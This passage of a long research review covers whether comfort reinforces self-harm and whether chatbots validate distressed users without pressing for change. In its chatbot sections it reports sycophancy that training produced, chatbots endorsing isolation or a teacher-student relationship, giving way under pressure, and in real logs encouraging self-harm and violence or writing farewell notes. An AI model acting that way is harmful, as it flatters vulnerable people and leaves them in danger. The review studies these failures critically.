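Störkel's thesis includes a second test, published by Hepp and colleagues in 2021, of whether self-harm brought the same 51 women comfort from other people. The women answered questions on a phone five times a day for two weeks and made an extra report whenever they hurt themselves, which they did 155 times in total. Other people were no more likely to help them or show them affection after self-harm, either by the next set of questions or on the following day. The women thought that fewer than 2% of the kind acts they recorded were reactions to an injury.

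Hepp and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone knew about each injury. If most were secret, as in Turner's study, they could have missed an effect of the known ones. But Turner found a rise in support even with the known and secret injuries combined, so secrecy can't fully explain why the two studies disagree.

Events before the injuries showed a clearer pattern. Someone had ignored the woman's needs or feelings just before 17.5% of the injuries she reported herself, compared with 6.4% of ordinary reports. The difference was similar for being let down. About two-thirds of the injuries followed none of the listed events, so other people were far from the only trigger. Still, an injury after an unanswered text, like Ruth's, fits these data better than one that brings a rush of sympathy.

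Teenagers' reports don't fit the idea of a social reward very well either. In *High-frequency ecological momentary assessment of emotional and interpersonal states*, Koenig, Klier and colleagues (2020) asked adolescent girls questions every hour. According to Störkel, the girls felt less attached to their mothers after injuring themselves, and there was no sign of a social benefit.

The review *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Harm Thoughts and Behaviors* describes another study, in which 118 adolescents in a psychiatric hospital rated how supported they felt each weekday. Each extra point of support from staff, on a ten-point scale, was associated with about a third lower odds of self-harm, and support from family had almost the same association. Support from friends and other patients had no clear association. The ratings covered the same period as the self-harm, so patients may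 have hurt themselves because staff seemed unsupportive, or staff may have become stricter after an injury. The review also lists a 2023 study by Christensen and colleagues in which higher support predicted lower odds of a later urge to self-injure, the opposite of Turner's next-day result.

### What happens over years

A habit might take longer than two weeks to strengthen. For *What happens when you tell someone you self-injure?*, Hasking, Rees and colleagues (2015) surveyed Australian secondary school students three times, a year apart, starting with 2,637. At the start, 526 had self-injured, and 308 of those had told someone. About two-thirds of the 308 had told someone their own age, usually a friend, and the rest had told an adult.

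Over the first year, injuries became less severe among students who told an adult but stayed about as severe among those who told a peer. Students who told an adult also felt increasingly supported by their friends, while those who told a peer felt less supported each year. If friends' sympathy were rewarding self-harm, we would expect both support and injuries to increase among students who told a peer, but neither did.

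The researchers didn't measure how anyone reacted, though, and some friends may have been frightened rather than sympathetic. Students who can tell a parent about self-harm probably already have better relationships at home, which could explain why they did better. A year or two later, students who had told anyone were also more likely to report having friends who self-injured. Hasking and colleagues worry about contagion, but friends who were already self-injuring may have confessed in return.

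Telling someone about self-injury didn't reliably lead to professional help. Most of the students who self-injured had sought help for some emotional problem, usually from friends, but only three said they wanted help with self-injury. Among the 36 who had sought no help at the start, those who had told someone about their self-injury were no more likely to seek help later than those who hadn't. Those who had confided in a peer were more likely to seek help later than those who had confided in an adult, but they mostly turned to their friends again.

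In the most recent long study, which began by accident, Schmidt, Otero and colleagues (2026) surveyed university students just before the pandemic and contacted them again in 2022 (*Differential Psychological and Social Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Spanish Youth*). Of the 241 who replied, 85 had injured themselves on at least five days in the year before the first survey. By the second survey, only 21 students met that threshold.

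Students who felt well supported at the start were less likely to be among the 21. Each extra point of support from friends, on a scale from 4 to 28, was associated with about 12% lower odds. But support no longer predicted self-injury after the researchers adjusted for borderline personality traits, which may affect both. The students who had been injuring themselves felt more supported by friends in 2022 than before, but those whose support had grown were no more or less likely to have stopped. Because so few students were still injuring themselves and 60% of the original sample was missing, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

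### How support could both protect and reinforce

General support can protect Ruth even if support that depends on self-harm reinforces it. If her sister visits every Sunday, Ruth is less lonely and gains no extra visit by hurting herself. The same number of visits might reinforce self-harm if her sister came only after an injury.

Most of the studies measured something like the number of visits. They suggest that people harm themselves less when they feel supported, although misery can also make other people seem unsupportive. To test whether support that depends on an injury reinforces self-harm, researchers would need to record who learned of each injury, whether those people became kinder than usual, and whether the person hurt herself again sooner than after injuries that brought no extra kindness. Turner has some evidence, from ten people, that support rises after others find out, but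 none of these studies shows that the rise leads to more self-harm.

That is a weak basis for telling a worried friend that her kindness is making things worse. Comfort could still make self-harm more frequent in particular people. For example, one woman's partner might be loving only after she has cut herself. An average across 51 women would hide her case, but a chain analysis might reveal it.

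### When families help someone avoid things

A girl with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is afraid of germs and asks her father to wash his hands again before he touches her plate. He does. She feels relieved and he gets a peaceful meal, so both are more likely to do the same next time. Clinicians call this *family accommodation*, which means that relatives change what they do to spare someone anxiety, by joining in rituals, answering the same worried question repeatedly, or helping the person avoid what she fears.

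*A meta-analysis of family accommodation and OCD symptom severity* (Wu, McGuire and colleagues, 2016) found a moderate correlation, about 0.4, between accommodation and worse symptoms. The correlation can't show which causes the other, because parents of a very ill child have more reason to give in.

A trial in which parents changed their behaviour gives better evidence. In *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 124 anxious children, aged 7 to 14, to cognitive behavioural therapy, which includes exposure, or to SPACE, in which therapists met only the parents and taught them to accommodate less. The children whose parents had SPACE improved about as much as those who had therapy themselves, and accommodation fell further in the SPACE families.

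SPACE teaches parents to acknowledge the child's fear and express confidence that she can cope with it, in words such as "I know this is really frightening, and I know you can handle it." Then they gradually stop doing the things that help her avoid it. This closely resembles Linehan's mixture of validation and pressure to change, though SPACE is a different treatment for different people.

The trial can't show that reducing accommodation caused the improvement. The parents also changed how they talked to their children, and no group went untreated, so some children might have improved anyway. But it does show that parents can stay warm while withdrawing their help with avoidance, and that anxious children can do well when they do. ChatGPT accommodated the panic patient by giving permission, much as a parent accommodates a frightened child by calling the school to say the child has a stomach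 ache.

### Asking again and talking it over

Comfort and accommodation are harder to separate when someone seeks reassurance, because the comforting answer is what they are asking for. *Excessive Reassurance Seeking, Depression, and Interpersonal Rejection* (Starr and Davila, 2008) pooled studies of people who habitually ask whether others really care about them. Across 38 studies, the correlation between such asking and depression was 0.32. This accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in depression, and depression may lead people to ask more.

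The correlation between reassurance-seeking and rejection by other people was only 0.14. On these figures, most people who often ask for reassurance don't face much more rejection, though some friends surely do get exasperated and pull away, as clinicians often describe. So the difference between a friend who tires of the question and a chatbot that keeps answering it may be smaller than it sounds.

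Friends can also keep a worry going through *co-rumination*, which means discussing the same problem over and over, speculating about it and dwelling on how bad it feels. *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (Rose, Carlson and Waller, 2007) followed 813 schoolchildren for six months. Both girls and boys who co-ruminated more developed closer friendships, but only the girls also became more depressed and anxious.

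The girls' results are the closest everyday example of what Finkelstein and Rizvi fear, since the conversations apparently improved the relationship while making the girls more distressed. But nobody assigned the girls to co-ruminate, so something else in their lives could have caused both the talking and the distress. Co-rumination also involves much more than comfort. Ruth and her sister would be co-ruminating if they spent three hours discussing what Joan's silence might mean, but not if her sister said "of course you're hurt" and they went for a walk.

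### The harm in holding back

Hepp and colleagues found that women were more likely to have felt ignored or rejected just before injuring themselves than at other times. A friend who withdraws after one injury to avoid reinforcing it may therefore help bring about the next. The researchers advise clinicians to concentrate on what sets self-harm off and how to manage the distress, rather than on how relatives respond afterwards.

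In the interview study *How many times did I not want to live a life*, some survivors of child sexual abuse said that telling someone about the abuse had set off or increased their self-harm or suicidal thoughts, particularly when they got too little help afterwards. Others said that self-harm had led them to tell someone, and that they then got good support. They were disclosing abuse rather than self-harm, so the parallel is loose, but a cold response to someone who discloses self-harm would probably do harm too.

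DBT therapists try to manage consequences without being cold, but some clients have experienced this as coldness anyway. Some of the clients Lawson and Farquharson interviewed about negative effects saw the treatment's consequences as punishments. One, Hallie, said they made her feel shame. Another client, Bea, said her therapists had called her crying "therapy-interfering behaviour", the DBT term for anything that gets in the way of treatment. She lost all her confidence because she "thought I was a terrible person".

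Shame is a particularly bad side effect of withholding warmth after self-harm. In Hepp's study, the women gave self-hatred or self-contempt as a reason for 38% of their injuries. If withholding warmth makes such a person despise herself more, it strengthens a common motive for self-harm even as it removes one possible reward.

The interviews can't show how many DBT clients feel this way, but Lawson and Farquharson cite estimates that 5% to 10% of psychological therapy clients in general experience negative effects. They also cite evidence that therapists are poor at noticing these effects and that clients rarely mention them unprompted. A DBT team that thinks it is calmly declining to reward self-harm could therefore fail to notice that its client is coming to see herself as disgusting.

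A friend who responds kindly to self-harm may reinforce it, but she can weaken that effect by also phoning on ordinary days, which would probably help anyway. Withdrawing her kindness is a harder mistake to correct if the reinforcement argument is wrong, because she will have taken support away from someone who had just hurt herself.

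## Do chatbots validate distressed users without asking for change?

Chatbots do not reliably sympathise with distressed users while challenging their unhelpful plans. Most now oppose plans that sound dangerous, and in an open crisis they usually urge the user to contact someone. But in tests they have readily approved of withdrawal and avoidance, which are easy to mistake for self-care.

### Why training favours agreement

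Companies train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their replies. In the usual method, raters pick the better of two replies to the same message. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the program scores highly. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, training pushes the chatbot towards agreement without anyone asking for flattery.

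A slight lean can become a strong habit. In the simplest textbook version of this training,

Odds of agreeing afterwards = odds of agreeing before × (p / (1 − p))^k

where p is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply, and k is how hard the training pushes towards what raters like. Suppose a chatbot starts by agreeing half the time (odds of 1), raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, and k is 10. The odds rise to about 58 to 1, so the chatbot now agrees about 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and companies also train for accuracy and safety, which can pull the other way.

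People seem to prefer chatbots that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more and were keener to use the chatbot again. They gave these ratings soon after reading the replies. If the patient with panic disorder had rated ChatGPT's advice to skip the appointment, they would probably have done so while they still felt soothed, before the two days indoors.

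The best-documented failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because users complained of excessive validation. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the problem "was not treated as a launch-blocking safety concern". OpenAI withdrew only that version and kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until later retiring the model there. Many of the findings on what chatbots tell distressed people concern GPT-4o.

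Continued use can mislead a company as much as ratings can. Vecchione's team interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them for longer. The participants said the chatbots helped them, but also that one-sided validation distorted how they saw things. Some kept using the chatbots anyway because therapy cost too much or they didn't want to burden their friends. A company that judged its chatbot by whether users came back would count these people as satisfied.

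### Does a warmer manner change the advice?

Companies also train chatbots to sound warm. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) studied what else this changes. They rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five models on the results, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama. They then gave the warm models and the originals questions with checkable answers, some of them medical.

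The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. *Nature* published the study in April 2026. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report a 40% increase in validating false beliefs in their summary for the Oxford Internet Institute.

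Warmth, rather than retraining in general, seems to be responsible. When the researchers trained two of the models to sound cold, the cold versions did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

The rewritten replies kept their original content, but training on them changed the substance of the models' answers as well as the tone. A company that trains a chatbot to be more sympathetic therefore can't assume that its advice will stay the same. But the experiment used questions with right answers and didn't include personal decisions, such as whether to skip an appointment. It makes it more plausible that warmth training also leads chatbots to approve of harmful coping, but it doesn't test this.

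### How often do chatbots approve of what users do?

In their *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models explicitly endorse something the user has done or plans to do. The models included GPT-4o and several open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action in about 87% of the replies that took a position, compared with 39% for people. Even the least sycophantic model was 38 percentage points above the human rate, according to The Decoder. In disputes where Reddit readers had judged the poster wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. When messages described harmful conduct of 20 kinds, including deception, irresponsibility and self-harm, the models endorsed the conduct in 47% of the replies that took a position.

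Most replies took no position, so they didn't count towards these rates. For a typical model, only 885 replies to the 3,027 requests for advice counted, and only 1,432 replies to the 6,560 statements about harmful conduct. When these models did take a position on advice questions, they usually sided with the user. A reply that comforts someone without commenting on her plan would not be counted, though it is the clearest example of validation without change. The 47% also covers all 20 kinds of harm together, so it isn't a rate for self-harm.

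### Ten chatbots and three troubled teenagers

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested whether ten chatbots would endorse bad ideas that a therapist would be expected to oppose. He played three fictional teenagers, who each proposed two such ideas to the chatbots. They were a depressed 15-year-old girl who had stopped going to school and taking her medication, a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode, and a 14-year-old boy in trouble with the law.

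| Proposal | Chatbots that endorsed it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The girl stays in her room for a month and talks to no human | 9 |
| The boy with mania drops out of school to start a street mission | 4 |
| The girl joins her AI friends "in eternity" | 3 |
| The 14-year-old dates a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| The 14-year-old takes a knife to school | 1 |
| The boy with mania tries cocaine | 0 |

Clark reports that the chatbots endorsed proposals in 19 of 60 opportunities (32%), although his tables add up to 20. The rate varied widely between proposals. The chatbots almost always opposed those involving cocaine and knives, which are obvious dangers. Three chatbots endorsed the proposal that used "eternity" as a euphemism for suicide, but Clark doubts that they understood the meaning.

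The girl's proposal to stay in her room is the one most like the panic patient's skipped appointment. She said that her urges to harm herself were weaker when she isolated herself, so withdrawing brought her relief, but it also cut her off from everyone who might help. The nine chatbots that approved called the idea things like "mature" and "thoughtful", and some offered to draft a letter to persuade her parents. In Linehan's terms, they could have validated her wish to be left alone, which made sense given how she felt, without praising the plan.

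Endorsements also varied by kind of chatbot. Among those sold as companions, Nomi endorsed five of the proposals and Replika endorsed three. Of two characters playing therapists on Character.AI, one endorsed three proposals and the other endorsed one. Among the products built for therapy or coaching, Earkick's panda endorsed three and the others endorsed one each. ChatGPT and Gemini, the two general-purpose chatbots, also endorsed one each.

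Clark wrote every message himself and chose the chatbots for variety, so the 32% isn't an estimate of what teenagers generally encounter. He also praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them for a clear answer. Several raised concerns at first and then gave way, and one wrote that it was there to support him "no matter what". A real teenager who badly wants permission might press just as hard. The study didn't compare the chatbots with human therapists, and it tested them as they were in 2025.

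### What chatbots told people who came to harm

Logs of real conversations are less artificial than tests, but the people who share them are unusual. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. The researchers used a Google model to label 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand.

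They counted more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. In over a third, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance. But "reflective summaries", in which the chatbot restated what the user had said, also counted as sycophancy and made up another large share. Such restating is the second of Linehan's six levels of validation. It is harmless in most conversations, though a chatbot that keeps reflecting a delusion back may make it seem more convincing.

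The users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged the painful feelings after about 66% of these and discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help after about 56%, so both responses were common, even among people who had come to harm. But after roughly 10%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. These failures are alarming, since one of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

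The chatbot resisted violent thoughts less. Users expressed them in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence after only about 17% of these and encouraged the thoughts after a third. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed that it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then seek retribution. Accepting such a belief makes it harder for a chatbot to object to the plan that follows from it.

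### Are newer models better?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users and had newer models write the next reply. In results from August 2026, every model was less sycophantic than the original chatbots and less likely to facilitate harm. Among the models tested, though, the newer and larger ones weren't consistently better, and how often models discouraged harm varied.

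Some of the apparent progress comes from how the researchers chose the conversations. When they gave the same stretches to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its new replies were also much better than those in the logs. They had selected conversations that went badly, and a second attempt at such a conversation will usually go better. The original chatbots may also have remembered earlier conversations with the user, whereas the replayed models saw only a short extract. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a longer extract, it produced more delusional content and did less to discourage violence.

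Axios' *Study* (2026) reports clearer improvement in a larger test, in which the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The leading models of August 2026 were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

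Transluce also found that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a chatbot may urge someone to get support and then write the note. This is better than writing the note without comment, but writing it is still harmful.

### Do chatbots feed reassurance-seeking?

In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a hypothesis very close to the clinicians' theory, that ordinary supportive behaviour becomes harmful when it reinforces whatever keeps a person unwell. For example, someone with OCD might ask a chatbot whether her hands are clean, feel better when it says yes, and soon ask again.

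The team had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play users with one of five problems, such as depression or OCD, and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or getting permission for something risky. For each of the 30 combinations, it talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to ten exchanges. Another model scored the 810 conversations for how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was.

The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and with users who wanted them to glorify extreme states or become their closest companion. They did least badly on OCD and reassurance-seeking, which should have been among the worst if chatbots' main fault were soothing people who need to face their fears.

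This result is evidence against the clinicians' view, though perhaps weak evidence. One more reassuring answer doesn't look alarming, so a general score for alarming behaviour may miss the harm it does. The researchers also examined the kinds of risk each group of users met, and for users with OCD, depression or insecure attachment, these tended to involve dependence, avoidance and reassurance, as the clinicians would expect. Because the users were simulated, the study can show what the chatbots wrote but not whether real users would have come back to ask again.

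Newer chatbots did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. Grok 4 had the worst average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best, but that Claude model also played the users, which may have helped it. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, although *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*.

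### What newer models do in a crisis

Chatbots have had a poor record with suicidal users. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test of 29 chatbots, none of which responded adequately as the user's risk escalated. According to Scienceline (2026), 24 were intended for mental health care and five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The study came out in August 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

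*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) is a much more detailed test. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a model drafted a list of what a good reply should do, and the clinicians revised the list and gave every item a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is the total weight of the items it satisfies divided by the total weight of all the items. If asking about safety is worth 15, naming the user's fear 10 and suggesting someone to call 5, a reply that does only the first two scores 25 out of 30, or 83%.

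The median score among the 25 models was 71.4%, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. Scores varied far more between kinds of item. This table leaves out safety disclaimers, which were on every list partly because the drafting instructions asked for them.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
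| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer practical sources of help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate the crisis | 46.0% | 74.6% |

The best evidence that the clinicians' complaint applies to recent models is the gap between their compassion and de-escalation scores. Several models satisfied more than 85% of the compassion items but fewer than half of the de-escalation items, a pattern Rein and colleagues describe as "warmth without intervention". The models also scored about the same when the user's situation was more urgent, averaging 70.0% when she was planning to harm herself and 71.9% when she was acting on the plan.

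The study's headline finding is that models missed at least one item about practical help in 35.3% of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis. They seldom offered sympathy alone, though. Of the 200 such conversations the researchers examined, 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The missing item was usually something more specific to the user's situation.

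Longer replies tended to score higher, partly because they can satisfy more items. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 across the models, and dropped from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. A distressed person may not want to read a reply that long. The total score was also only weakly related to clinicians' overall judgement of whether a reply was adequate, so the separate rows are more informative than the ranking.

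To find out why models missed these items, the researchers showed each of 22 models two replies, one of its own and one that satisfied an item it had missed, and asked which was better. The models mostly chose their own. When told what the item was, they could usually pick out the reply that satisfied it. This pattern is what one would expect if training had rewarded something other than the missing behaviour, but the test can't show that training was the cause. It also doesn't settle whether the clinicians' version was always better.

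One model had a different fault. It returned nothing in 7.5% of the conversations, including about a third of those where the user's agitation was escalating but under 1% of those about planning suicide. A blank reply offers neither acceptance nor help with change, and if Linehan is right about invalidation, some users would respond by writing something more extreme.

### Quiet problems and open crises

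Chatbots do worse when the danger is less obvious. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests that the company Mpathic published in May 2026, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role-played conversations about suicide. The six models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up slowly. According to a press release carried by WBOC, all six did worse in conversations about eating disorders.

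Eating disorders are a good test of how chatbots respond when a user's feeling is understandable but her way of coping with it is harmful. Someone who skips dinner because she feels out of control may never write anything alarming. She might ask for a low-calorie lunch or say she is proud of her discipline. A chatbot could respond kindly to every message while helping her eat less.

The same difference appeared in Clark's study, where the chatbots opposed using cocaine but approved of staying in a bedroom for a month. Finkelstein and Rizvi's patients also fit the pattern, since neither a skipped appointment nor a question about being likeable would look like an emergency. If the pattern is general, crisis tests will miss much of what worries clinicians, and companies could improve their results on those tests without changing how their chatbots respond to avoidance.

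### Advice that comes too soon

Some evidence suggests the opposite fault, that chatbots give advice before they understand the problem. OLMo-2-32b, the model that therapists tested by playing suicidal clients, urged them to reach out to someone but seldom invited them to say more. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* comments that the model "says something kind, and then closes the door". Its encouragement was often vague, and only 41% of its replies named a specific resource such as a crisis line.

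OLMo did ask for change, because contacting another person is an action. It offered little validation, at least beyond the lower levels. A listener has to know a client's history to explain her despair by it, and OLMo rarely asked. Linehan's first clients had a similar complaint when their therapists went straight to solving problems. Few distressed people are likely to use OLMo, an open-source model, but GPT-4.1 also leaned towards advice in Chu's study, more than Character.AI or Replika did.

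So "validation without change" is a poor description of chatbots in general. It fits the companion services better than it fits GPT-4.1, and replies about avoidance better than replies about suicide. GPT-4.1 might comfort Ruth, suggest a breathing exercise and recommend a therapist in its first reply. That reply would contain both acceptance and change, but the chatbot still wouldn't know what Joan's silence meant to Ruth, whether Ruth had tried breathing exercises before, or whether she was safe.

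A chatbot that asks few questions can be too soft and too quick to advise at the same time. It lacks information about what set the problem off and which part of the user's response makes sense, so it can only comfort and advise her in general terms. A DBT therapist would use a chain analysis to find out both.

### Suggesting a skill and checking whether she used it

Advice is also only the first step in what DBT therapists mean by change. If Ruth's therapist suggests that Ruth go to a neighbour's house the next time she wants to hurt herself, the therapist asks the following week whether she went. If Ruth didn't go, they work out what stopped her. The neighbour may have been away, or Ruth may have been too ashamed to knock, and each problem needs a different plan.

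These audits can't show whether chatbots do this. Clark's conversations lasted 15 to 30 minutes, the simulated users in Weilnhammer's study stopped after ten exchanges, and *DistressBench* graded a single reply. A chatbot could get full marks in all three without asking what happened next. Even within a conversation, some models dropped their earlier suggestions. When Rein and colleagues examined the sample of replies with missing items, they found that in 21% of the longer conversations the model had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of its final reply.

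The few longer tests had discouraging results. Testers for *DistressBench* also held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, trying to draw out bad behaviour. *DistressBench* recorded sycophantic engagement in 15 of them. In Chu's four weekly conversations, GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions about distress as the weeks went by, although a therapist would have had more to follow up.

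## What happens to distressed users who get this kind of support?

One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot can make people more convinced that they are in the right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. Three weeks of such conversations can make them slightly less satisfied with the people around them. Both findings come from experiments, which provide the best evidence of cause. But most of the participants were ordinary adults, and none of the experiments measured whether people harmed themselves, avoided things they feared or kept asking for reassurance.

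### After one conversation about a conflict

Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots endorse users' actions far more often than people do, and also tested how endorsement affects users. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table compares participants who got endorsement with those who got criticism.

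| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest in the real quarrels, perhaps because people had their own memories to weigh against the chatbot's opinion. Their willingness to repair things fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Among participants who also wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. Nobody followed up with participants to see whether the real quarrels ended.

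These results support one part of the reinforcement argument, that permission changes what people intend to do. A chatbot that tells Ruth blocking Joan is healthy probably makes her less likely to ask Joan what happened. Applying the results to the patient with panic disorder requires a further inference, because that patient was weighing fear rather than guilt.

A warm, human-sounding reply had no more effect on participants' intentions than a neutral, machine-like one, and the harm came from the endorsement itself. Linehan would expect this, since she objects to validating the invalid, not to kindness. A company therefore couldn't fix the problem by making its chatbot sound colder.

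The experiments compared endorsement with criticism, so they can't show whether endorsement made people worse or criticism made them better. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition and note that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. If so, Ruth may well hear approval in a reply that comforts her without mentioning her plan.

A later experiment with 1,099 people did include a neutral chatbot (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing the other side. The researchers measured different outcomes from those in the *Science* experiments, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, some of the gap that Cheng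 and colleagues found may come from the benefits of criticism.

### After three weeks of agreement

In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. The three chatbot groups had twelve conversations over three weeks. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. For the neutral version, the researchers used a second pass of the model to remove any validating language.

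The researchers also chose topics on which agreement could do harm. Participants discussed something unwise they were considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship, neglecting sleep or relying on an unhealthy way of coping. This makes the study unusually relevant to the clinicians' argument, even though the researchers didn't recruit people in distress.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood after conversations. They also rated their social lives slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people, so the chatbot seems to have changed how participants felt about their social lives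 without making them socialise less.

The sycophantic group also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family when they wanted advice. A statistical analysis suggested that their satisfaction fell mainly where the chatbot came close to making them feel as understood as the people in their lives did. This fits the idea that effortless understanding makes ordinary friends look worse, but the researchers didn't randomly vary how understood people felt, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

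Feeling understood by the chatbot brought ordinary users none of the wider benefits that people get from an understanding friend. They felt no more understood by others and became no more willing to admit that they might be wrong. Comfort without pressure therefore did them little lasting good, but it didn't make them miserable, since their general mood over the three weeks didn't differ from that of people with the neutral or challenging chatbot.

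The experiment provides only indirect evidence about harmful coping. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot intended more strongly to act on its advice, which was also more self-focused. But Ibrahim and colleagues report these intentions for all topics together, and they don't report whether people who discussed a bad habit went on to indulge it more.

In a shorter experiment, the same team asked 592 people to discuss a personal problem with a chatbot and then imagine raising it with someone they trusted. After talking to the sycophantic version, people expected to work a little harder to make that person understand and were more likely to feel they had talked about the problem enough. That is a loss for someone who needs her sister's honest opinion, but it might be a relief for someone who would otherwise have spent three hours going over the same unanswered text.

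### What friendliness and heavy use do

Chatbots can also hold people's attention by acting like friends, which is different from agreeing with them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open model to produce five versions. The coldest was formal and impersonal, while the warmest joked, confided in users and claimed to have feelings. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to use one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

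The friendlier versions made people more attached. Participants were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. They also felt a little better straight after each conversation, though this effect faded over the month. The friendlier versions made no detectable difference to scores on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing.

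Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal troubles or British politics. After a month, those who had discussed their troubles had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because discussing politics helped people more. Compared with a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, people who discussed their troubles were no worse off, while those who discussed politics had improved. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people to the separate group at random.

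The best-known trial in this area provides limited evidence about the effects of agreement because it didn't vary how agreeable the chatbot was. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation.

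The assigned conditions made little difference. Voice users ended up less lonely than text users by an estimated 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned to personal topics ended up lonelier, by about the same amount, than people who talked about whatever they liked, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. These comparisons don't rest purely on random assignment, because voice users talked for longer and the researchers adjusted for time spent.

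People usually quote the finding that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how they had started. But the participants chose how long to talk. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth, and he may also talk to ChatGPT more. The trial can't distinguish him from someone the chatbot made lonely.

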